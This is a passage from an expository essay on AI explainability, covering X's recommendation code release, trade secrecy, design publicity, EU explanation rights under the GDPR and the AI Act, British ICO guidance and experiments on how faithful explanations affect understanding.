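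Whether this LoA is a good one depends on the receiver and the purpose. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) uses the example of a person who has built a Lego model of Hogwarts. If her listeners want to build one themselves, she has to explain how she did it in a way that can guide them. Code is very good for this purpose. It suits an engineer who wants to build a similar system, or to find out why this one crashes when an applicant has no income, but the applicant wants to do neither.

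*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* argues that how much to disclose about a system depends on the context. In a high-stakes lawsuit or an accident investigation, disclosing the code, training data and testing data would be warranted and probably required. For most everyday purposes, a descriptive overview would be enough, much like a car manual that explains how to use the car and what its limits are. The paper uses the IEEE's list of what such a manual should contain, including non-technical information about the system's development, use, data and performance.

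The code of a working product is also seldom a single program. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* notes that any deployed AI product has so many technical and social layers that no single actor can fully understand it. A bank's scoring program might take its figures from a credit bureau's database and pass its result to another program that sets interest rates. If the bank published only the scoring program, an expert could read every line and still miss the reason for a bad decision.

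### What experts can do with published code

Publishing code can still be useful. If a bank publishes its code with the weights, documentation and enough test data, outside experts can do several things they couldn't do before.

Published code can help advisers check a bank's other explanations of its decisions. Suppose a bank rejects an application and its letter blames a missed payment. An adviser with her own copy of the model could run the application again without the missed payment. If the model still rejected it, she would have shown within a minute that the letter was misleading. Publication would give her the free access to the model that Watson and Floridi's explanation game assumes, and the applicant would benefit from the code indirectly, through the adviser.

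They can also look for errors and bias that the bank has missed or chosen not to disclose. Tsamados and colleagues cite the argument that outside scrutiny of a model, its datasets and the records of where the data came from can help correct unwanted bias. If the code includes the training procedure and the data are available, another team can try to reproduce the model and check whether the results are similar.

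Publishing code can also provide evidence about who is responsible for a system's behavior. Programmers normally keep a record of each change to their code, with a date and a name. If a lender's threshold rose, this record may show who raised it and sometimes why. A published copy without the history would show much less. But the person who typed the change may have been following a manager's instructions, which are more likely to be in an e-mail than in the code.

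*Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how companies could put AI principles into practice, explains why reading code isn't enough for an audit. Some AI systems keep learning and change their internal logic over time, so auditors have to keep testing what these systems do and how they affect people. Outside auditors also tend to examine only parts of a system, usually after it has gone into use and may already have done harm. They may also lack the expertise or computing power for the job.

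Engineers can also revise the code at any time. Tsamados and colleagues note that Google continually changes its search algorithm, so people affected by it would have to keep updating their understanding. They add that too much information can overwhelm people and make an algorithm more opaque to them. A bank might therefore avoid scrutiny by releasing two million lines of code without a guide.

### The release of X's recommendation code

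On 31 March 2023, Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses posts for users' "For You" feeds. The code showed that the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts for a user. A neural network with about 48 million weights then estimated how likely the user was to react to each post in various ways, and a formula combined these probabilities into a score. Twitter also published the formula's multipliers, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a report.

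Outsiders could learn a fair amount from this. A 10% chance of a like added 0.05 to a post's score, while a 1% chance of a reply added 0.135. So a post that started a conversation or an argument could outrank one that far more people would like. According to Twitter's notes, engineers had originally chosen the multipliers so that each kind of reaction contributed about equally on average, and replies are much rarer than likes. Someone who saw the numbers without the notes would probably have concluded, wrongly, that Twitter valued a reply 27 times as much as a like, just as the applicant might misread the bank's −5.

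People who read the published code could not learn why a particular user saw a particular post. Twitter withheld the neural network's weights and the training data, citing users' safety and privacy, so nobody outside the company could calculate the probabilities that went into the formula. Readers had only the last step of the calculation and a description of the earlier steps.

Readers of the code also found labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican, or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and they soon removed them. The published code was consistent with this explanation, but a copy from one day could not show how the company had used the labels on other days. The release still made Twitter slightly more accountable, because the company had to answer questions about labels that the public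 would probably never have heard of otherwise.

Some of the most useful evidence about the feed came from studying its output rather than its code. In February 2023, the month before the release, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter selected for several hundred users with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. The selected posts expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Someone who read the formula might have suspected this, but could not have established it without knowing what people on Twitter write and reply to.

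In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok model made by Musk's company xAI. X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-made feature and relied almost entirely on the network. The final score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but this time X did not publish the values of the multipliers. Readers could therefore learn less about the company's priorities from this code than from the 2023 release. This was partly because X disclosed less and partly because the system had changed. Readers can learn less from a system's code as engineers replace written rules with learned weights.

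### Gaming

Companies that refuse to publish often say that people would use the information to cheat. Floridi and colleagues cite two of Ghani's examples. One is the police officer who behaves carefully until the count resets. In the other, a school judges teachers partly by the share of their students whom a trained model puts above a certain risk of failing. If the model relies heavily on maths grades and the teachers know this, a teacher can inflate those grades to lower the students' predicted risk, and students who need help then don't get it.

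These examples are a weaker objection to publishing code than they may seem. The teacher needs to know only that maths grades matter, which she could learn from one sentence in a staff meeting. Ghani argues that the police models are easy to game *because* they are easy to understand. If the school published the code of a neural network, most teachers would be no better able to cheat than before, whereas a clear explanation suited to teachers would tell them exactly what to do. Gaming is therefore a problem for intelligibility in general, and it gets worse as explanations improve.

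Publishing weights carries a special risk because a person with a complete copy of the model can try thousands of made-up applications in private until one succeeds. Few people have the skills to do this, and Tsamados and colleagues warn that if only those with high digital literacy can game an algorithm, the result is another form of inequality. In the loan case, a broker with a programmer on her staff could coach her clients, while an applicant on her own would get nothing from the release.

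The seriousness of the worry depends on the model's inputs. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, imagines a model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Good clothes may go with a high income, but buying a suit doesn't make anyone more likely to repay a loan. Kroll thinks the lender should reject such a model when checking its validity, even if nobody knows how it works. Secrecy would keep applicants from dressing up to get a loan, but the model would still be bad. The teacher's case is harder, because grades are a sensible sign of how a student is doing until the person who awards them has a reason to change them. The school could publish everything and stop using the model to judge teachers, which seems better than keeping it secret from them.

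### Trade secrets

The other common reason for secrecy is competition. In *On Explainable AI, Trade Secrets, and Bread*, Tigard gives the example of his local bakery, where he buys bread every few days and enjoys it without knowing exactly how the baker makes it. If he asked for the ingredients and the oven temperature, the baker might well refuse, since the bread is among the best in town.

The comparison helps to show what a company can reasonably keep secret. A customer can judge the bread by eating it and go elsewhere if he doesn't like it, but a refused applicant can't judge the bank's model from the refusal, which looks the same whether the model is good or bad. Even a baker with a secret recipe has to tell a customer with a nut allergy whether the bread contains nuts. That answer gives the customer what he needs and is of almost no use to a rival. Similarly, the bank's letter reveals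 only one applicant's debt ratio and one threshold, although a competitor who collected enough such letters could eventually work out a formula with only three inputs.

So trade secrecy is a fairly strong objection to publishing everything, but a weak one to explaining individual decisions. It is also a weaker objection to sharing information with an auditor who has promised confidentiality, though Morley, Elhalal and colleagues warn that concerns about trade secrets and consumer data may make outside audits impossible unless legislatures change the law. They consider audits by a separate team inside the company. Such a team would have full access but may find it hard to criticise a profitable product.

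The commercial value of a trained model often lies in its weights and training data, while the code may use methods that every competitor knows. Companies therefore have an incentive to publish only the code, which lets them claim to be transparent while withholding what an outsider would need to explain any decision.

### Publishing the design

Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose a different kind of disclosure, called "design publicity". They start from the idea that an algorithm's transparency can be defined at different levels of abstraction, and choose one that treats the algorithm as a product designed for a purpose. In their view, the organisation should publish the system's goal, a measure of how far the system achieves it, and evidence of how the organisation obtained that measure.

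In the loan case, the bank would have to state that its model estimates whether its own loan officers would have approved an application, and report, say, that it agrees with them nine times out of ten. Publishing this would be awkward, because people would ask why the bank had not tried to predict repayment instead. They could not have raised that question from the five lines of Python, which would be the same whichever goal the bank had chosen. A paragraph about the model's design is therefore more useful than the complete code for judging whether the bank should use the model at all.

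Loi and colleagues also make a bolder claim, based on John Rawls's account of procedural justice. They argue that if a model pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree and the organisation applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even when the prediction behind it is wrong. This is plausible for errors that nobody could have avoided, but not for the applicant whose income a clerk mistyped. Even if the bank's goal, success rate and consistency were all beyond reproach, the refusal would still be a mistake that she could have corrected if somebody had shown her the figure. In their summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's reviewers welcome design publicity but would also keep explanations of individual decisions, partly to check whether anything went wrong.

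### Whether calling software inscrutable is a category error

Kroll reaches a similar recommendation with a different argument. He denies that any software is completely inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose, and before they use it they decide that it is good enough for that purpose. They must have reasons for this decision, which others can ask for and criticise. People can also understand a system from the outside, through its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll therefore accuses critics who say that nobody can understand a system of a "category error", because they look for values in the machine when they should look at the people who designed it and chose to use it.

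He has little faith in explanations of single decisions. They tend to describe the mechanism and leave out its context, they may be plausible stories that support a bad model, and they can't show how the system treats whole groups. He would rather policy required organisations to record and disclose their assumptions, design choices and reasons for thinking the system adequate. He notes that aircraft are also very complex, yet their makers can give robust guarantees of safety.

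The charge of a category error seems too strong. An engineer who says she can't work out why a neural network refused this applicant is reporting what she can and can't do with her tools, not attributing values to the network. She may be right even if the bank has documented every choice it made. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of trained models are generally difficult to understand. His conclusion that no system is *wholly* inscrutable can be true even if nobody knows why the network refused the applicant.

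Kroll is also describing what responsible organisations do. Some apply machine learning to whatever data they have without asking what the results should capture, so they have no good reasons to disclose. Kroll says we should call this malpractice. He regards the opacity as the organisation's own choice, perhaps a lazy one, and thinks it should not excuse anyone. Tsamados and colleagues report a similar warning from Kirsten Martin, that the difficulty of explaining trained models, though real, must not become an incentive to build complex systems to escape responsibility.

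This part of his argument supports the accountability half of explicability better than the intelligibility half. Even if the bank's engineers cannot reconstruct the refusal, its directors can still say who approved the model, what tests they relied on, and why they preferred it to one their staff could read. A regulator could require those answers before the bank makes its first loan with the model, whether or not the bank publishes the code.

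## What European law requires to be explained, and to whom

In the European Union, a loan applicant who is refused by an automated system can already demand an explanation from the bank. From December 2027, a company that sells the bank a new scoring model will also have to explain the model to the bank. These duties come from two laws, which are binding, unlike the recommendations of the OECD and UNESCO. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and protects people whose personal data an organisation uses. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

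The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, two years before Floridi and colleagues proposed explicability, so their principle can't have shaped it. The AI Act came later and resembles their argument in places, but that doesn't show that they influenced it.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

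Three other articles require a bank to tell the applicant about any automated decision-making of this kind and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the decision-making for her. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from her directly, Article 14 when it gets them from another source, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 when she asks what data it holds on her.

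None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It occurs in Recital 71, which lists the safeguards people should have against automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". The recital's example of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

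### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied this in 2017. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR guarantees only the first, as a "right to be informed". *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute.

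The wording gives them a good deal of support. A bank has to supply the information under Article 13 when it collects the applicant's data, before it has made a decision, so it can describe only how it scores applications in general. Article 15 repeats the phrase word for word, which suggests that the phrase means the same thing there. The phrase also refers to "envisaged" consequences, which have yet to happen. On this reading, the bank could send every applicant the same leaflet about debts, employment and payment history, and the refused applicant would have no right to anything more.

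Their opponents could reply that the right to contest a decision is hard to use without knowing the reasons for it. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) makes this argument and finds an implicit right to explanation in the rights to human intervention and challenge. In a 2019 article, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued more generally that what transparency requires often depends on a person's other rights. Someone with a right to correction has to be able to see errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors a company used. Kaminski's view is close to Floridi's rule that the purpose of an explanation should determine its observables, although she derives it from legal rights.

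Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the law contained a right to explanation, but they could still want it to contain one. Floridi was therefore consistent when he recommended, a year later, that people should be able to obtain explanations of important decisions.

Many scholars also doubted that the right would achieve much even if it existed. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), they noted that many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. A loan decision, for example, isn't solely automated if a loan officer really considers each application and treats the score as one piece of evidence among several.

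### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it.

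CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more. By the time it lost, in October 2019, it had told her only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it supplied nothing further after the ruling. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision in the Viennese administrative court, which referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

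"Equal weighting" was not enough because it does not show which factors raised or lowered a person's score. In an invented example, a company scores people from 0 to 100 on age, address and sex and takes the average. One woman gets 80 for age, 20 for address and 50 for sex, and another gets 20, 80 and 50. Both average 50, and the company can truthfully tell both that the weights were equal, but address lowered the first woman's score and age lowered the second's.

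The company gave CK information, including a score, that indicated her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the company had given her false information.

Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation even though it was the phone operator that had refused her. This followed from a 2023 Court of Justice ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises that ruling, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to offer someone a contract.

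### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice began by comparing translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish one for "significant", while the German and English words can imply both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must have all of these qualities. Article 12 of the GDPR also requires it to be concise, easily accessible and in plain language.

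They then considered the purpose of the information, which for automated decisions is mainly to let a person exercise her rights to give her point of view and to contest the result. She can't do this properly if she doesn't understand the reasons for the decision. The judges therefore held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in her case, so the 2017 denial of such a right is no longer accurate as an account of EU law. They cited Recital 71 to support this interpretation of the article.

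The Court of Justice required the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's personal data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or describing every step of the process in detail, does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain the process even if it is complex. The expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's scores over a year so that she could check the calculation, but the Court of Justice did not adopt these proposals.

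For a profile like CK's, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The bank does this when it tells the loan applicant that a debt ratio of 0.28 would have got her the loan. But the judgment doesn't settle which differences a company has to mention. Under the judgment, the purpose of the explanation is to help someone contest a decision, not do better next time, and these two purposes can call for different observables. The data about CK included her date of birth, address and sex. If the company told her that a man with otherwise the same data would have passed, she couldn't use this to improve her score, but she would have a very good reason to contest the decision.

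The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must be able to check for herself that an explanation is true. It argued that otherwise any company could supply false information and the right would be useless. The Court of Justice answered only part of this. The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must by law be faithful to the real assessment, so a company would break the law if it blamed a missed payment for a refusal caused by debts. CK can also request her personal data and check them, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached its actual assessment. But the judges did not give her a way to test an explanation against the model. If she suspects that an explanation is false, she will probably need a regulator or a court to investigate.

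### Trade secrets

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

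This arrangement is sensible because it takes the decision away from the party with the most to gain from secrecy. It also adds the authority as another receiver, which can study a formula that would be useless to CK in order to judge the company's claim of secrecy. The judgment gives the authority little guidance on how to do so, beyond proportionality and the GDPR's warning that trade secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

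### The AI Act's duty to the user of a system

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their work. If a software firm sells the bank its scoring model, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. An annex to the Act, Annex III, lists many of these by use, and it includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. (Robbins would presumably approve, since he saw no need to explain why a model flags a card payment.)

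The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The receiver is therefore the bank, and the purpose is proper use. The provider must also supply instructions that the bank can understand. They have to cover, among other things:

- who the provider is and how to contact it
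- what the system is intended for
- how accurate it is, and what might make it less so
- known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- how human beings can oversee it

Much of this matches what Kroll, and also Loi and colleagues, wanted organisations to disclose. The item on groups would cover a mole classifier that does worse on dark skin. The intended purpose is what Floridi and colleagues call the system's goal, although here the provider has to disclose it to the bank, not the applicant.

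It is less clear whether the bank will learn why the model refused a particular person. To "interpret" an output of 0.30 could mean knowing that it is an estimated probability of approval, or knowing what in the applicant's file made it so low. The bank needs to know the latter to write its letter. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems may have no such capacity. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", judged by the provider's and deployer's other legal duties, and leaves the level of abstraction to the provider.

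### The AI Act's duty to the person affected

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

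The most useful difference between Article 86 and the GDPR is that Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant partly because of a low score and partly because of her bank statements. The GDPR right may not apply, because the officer used independent judgment. Under Article 86, the bank would have to explain what part the score played, which matters to an applicant who wants to know whether anyone really looked at her file.

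Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal will usually fall under the GDPR instead. Medical devices belong mainly to a different annex, Annex I, so a patient whose doctor relied on a mole classifier would generally have no claim under Article 86. An opinion published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right may have little practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

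Article 86 does not define the "main elements" of a decision or give a purpose for the explanation. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumers' federation BEUC proposes that the purpose should be to enable a person to recognise a breach of the AI Act or of her fundamental rights, so that she can complain to the authorities. BEUC argues that the judgment in CK's case should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because the judges derived the scope of the GDPR right from its purpose and from fundamental rights, and the same reasoning fits the AI Act. That seems right, but the result depends on the purpose. To detect a breach of the AI Act, an applicant might need to know whether the provider had tested the model properly or whether anyone at the bank supervised it, and the letter about her debt ratio would not include either.

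BEUC, which lobbies for consumers, also wants official guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would give reasons within a fixed time whenever they refused to explain. Article 86 contains neither rule.

Lenders may face a further duty. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the EU's consumer credit directive contains a similar right, in language close enough to the GDPR's that one can help interpret the other, though not everyone accepts this.

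### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's main requirements were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

| Rule | Receiver | Position in December 2026 |
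|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | the person subject to an automated decision | in force since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | the deployer | postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those in products under Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the person affected | formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably has no effect until 2 December 2027 |

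The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which began to apply on the original date, but it did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials about the draft, concluded that until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk, and rules such as Article 86 have no "practical effect" because nobody is subject to them. The final text postpones Article 6 in the same way, so the reasoning should still hold. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the lawmakers knew about the problem and still did not postpone the article. A court might accept this argument, but she would be unwise to count on it, and if the refusal was automatic, she can still rely on the GDPR.

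According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a joint opinion from Europe's data protection authorities invited the lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Article 13 was still postponed along with the other duties.

Some systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. (Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this means that a bank that installs a scoring model in 2026 and leaves its design alone might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 even in 2035. Neither Article 111 nor the related recital states whether retraining a model on new data changes its design. The answer could determine whether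 a bank that retrains its model every year has to give explanations.

### The British regulator's contextual factors

The EU rules name receivers but give companies little help in writing for them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to fill this gap with guidance, which advises organisations and is not itself law. In the April 2024 text of the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, the choice of explanation depends on five things, which the ICO identified partly through research with members of the public:

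- the domain, such as health care or criminal justice
- the impact of the decision on the person
- the kind of data behind it
- how urgent the decision is
- the audience

The ICO matches these to six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a responsibility explanation tells people whom to contact about it. The others cover data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. For instance, if a decision is urgent, the ICO expects people to care most about what will happen to them and whether the system is safe, so it prioritises impact and safety explanations. A mortgage applicant will expect reasons that follow established lending standards.

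The ICO's advice about data is the most relevant to the loan case. The ICO recommends giving the rationale when a decision depends on something a person can change, such as her spending, so that she can adapt. If the decision depends on her genes, she may prefer to hear what the result means for her. Helping someone get a better result next time is a purpose of explanation that the Court of Justice did not emphasise. But the advice doesn't cover whether the bank should tell the applicant to pay off her debts or to wait.

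The ICO also recognises that other audiences need other explanations. Staff who use a model need enough depth to reason from the evidence and to know the model's limits, while auditors need information at a level "fit for the purpose of the relevant review". This is nearly Floridi's rule for choosing a level of abstraction, though the page does not cite him, and it is equally vague about what the level should be.

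The ICO's weakest advice concerns people who know nothing about the subject or the technology. The ICO suggests that an explanation of responsibility or safety may help them more than the reasons for the decision, partly so that they "can be reassured", though it adds that plain reasons can still be useful. A bank could easily take this as permission to send a refused applicant a comforting letter with a telephone number, but without the income figure she might need to correct. If a bank in Vienna sent such a letter after an automated refusal and told her nothing more when she asked, it would be breaking the law as the Court of Justice now interprets it. That judgment does not bind British courts, because the Court gave it after the United Kingdom had left the EU.

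## What experiments show about explanations fitted to their receivers

The ICO expects customers, staff and auditors to need different explanations, and Floridi's rule for choosing a level of abstraction (LoA) depends on the same expectation. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people do better with explanations fitted to them. These experiments usually measure understanding, trust or the quality of people's decisions, which are easy to confuse.

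An explanation could raise a loan officer's trust in the bank's trained model without improving her understanding of it or her decisions. She understands the model if she can predict what it would do with a different application. She trusts it if she expects it to help her. She makes good decisions if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

The explanation should also be faithful, but few experiments on people vary faithfulness, so much of the evidence about it comes from separate research on language models.

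### Tools for explaining, and who uses them

In 2019 Morley and colleagues looked for tools that could help developers put the five principles into practice. They reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools they found by principle and by seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after launch. The largest group was for explicability at the testing stage, where developers could use LIME, SHAP or many other statistical methods to learn why a model gave certain outputs. They found almost no tools for deployment, when the system goes live.

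Morley and colleagues suggest two reasons for this concentration. Interpreting an output looks like a mathematical problem, so it attracts technical solutions. Explicability is also linked to the other four principles, so developers may hope to satisfy them all by explaining the system. Morley and colleagues call explicability a "second order principle" and deny that it is a moral principle like the others. This is close to what critics of the fifth principle say, and Floridi was a co-author.

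This pattern makes it harder to fit explanations to their receivers, because the receiver during testing is usually an engineer. The loan applicant receives an explanation only after deployment, when few tools were available to help her. Morley and colleagues also doubted that the statistical methods helped developers give people meaningful explanations, and they found most of the tools in the grid hard to use, with little documentation or guidance. They were wary of explanations that describe what would have changed the result, because there are so many possible ones. For example, a lender that refused a woman a mortgage because of her gender could truthfully tell her that she would have got it with a much higher income.

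More people who work on AI seem to want practical help with ethics than have used it. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 of them. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, though 28% thought they would be useful. Fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern, which is a bad sign for the accountability half of explicability. The researchers recruited people through social media and mailing lists, so the sample probably leaned towards those who already cared about ethics.

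More recent evidence about use is limited. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) returned to the grid, which they say contained 106 tools, removed those no longer available, and built an open-source guide from the rest. They emailed a survey about the guide to 40 companies working on self-driving cars and got nine responses. The respondents found the guide relatable but wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples. Nine responses are too few to show much about the industry, but the complaint is the same one Morley and colleagues made six years earlier.

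In *Beyond the black box*, Solaimani and Long (2025) propose a framework for assessing a financial firm's progress on transparency, interpretability and accountability. They checked it by interviewing experts, who thought firms should introduce explicability step by step and apply it consistently. Such interviews can show that professionals find a framework sensible, but not that it helps refused customers understand their refusals.

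A language model can now rewrite one explanation for several audiences, which comes closer to choosing an LoA automatically. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested this with explanations of task plans, written for AI experts, experts in the field concerned, or non-experts. Independent evaluators often couldn't tell which audience an explanation was for. In a farming example, they recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts, which is worse than guessing among the three audiences. In a construction example, they recognised 36.7% of the non-expert versions. Asking a model to write for a lay person evidently doesn't guarantee a text that looks written for one, particularly when the content stays technical. A reader might still find such a text helpful, since having evaluators guess the audience doesn't measure helpfulness.

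### A simple formula and an apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. The researchers asked 3,800 people in all to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a trained model, which was a weighted sum, like the bank's. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. For some the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

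In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict, and in that sense they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, even though following the model would have improved their estimates.

The more surprising result came from a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights had the cause of this error on their screens, yet they corrected the prediction *less* than those who saw no weights (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

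Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the formula to notice the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights more or less disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before hearing about a model, and those who then saw the weights caught mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

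The explanation in these experiments was completely faithful, since it was the formula itself, and it improved understanding. But it made people worse at catching a serious error, which was one of the main things supporters of interpretable models hoped it would help with. The participants were lay people with no money at stake in the apartments, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms at once. However, a loan officer on her 200th application of the week may not be much more alert than the participants were.

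The warning about the apartment is also an explanation, at another LoA. It used one observable, whether the apartment was unusual, and it was better for catching errors than the complete formula. Floridi's rule can easily accommodate this result, but nobody predicted it, including the researchers, who had left open which way the effect would go.

### How faithful an explanation must be to help

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand more when an explanation is more faithful. They showed 200 people wavy lines on a graph and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. Each line contained either a peak, which meant A, or a valley, which meant B. Random peaks and valleys of about the same size surrounded it, so nobody could find the right one by eye. A heat map highlighted the part of the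 line that had supposedly determined the AI's classification.

For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right part. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right part. Everyone practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

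| Overlap with the right part | Correct predictions | People who named the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing faithfulness from 100% to 70% lowered performance by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for a study of this kind. The result for 85% was inconclusive, so slightly unfaithful explanations may or may not do harm. Below that, hardly anyone did much better than chance, and making the explanation even less faithful made little difference.

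Even with the perfectly faithful explanation in the top row, some people predicted very well but others did little better than guessing, and only about a quarter could name the pattern. One reason may be that the heat map showed people where to look but not what to look for. In Floridi's terms, its observable was the importance of each part of the line, while the rule concerned the line's shape. Adding "it checks whether this part goes up or down" to the explanation would probably have helped nearly everyone, though Baer and colleagues did not test this.

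The experiment used no real AI, so the researchers could set the faithfulness of the explanations exactly. They decided in advance which class each line belonged to and told participants that an AI had classified it. This isolates the effect well but is a poor guide to how faithful real explanations are. The task also prevented participants from using background knowledge, which a loan officer or doctor would normally have.

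### Lay people and doctors

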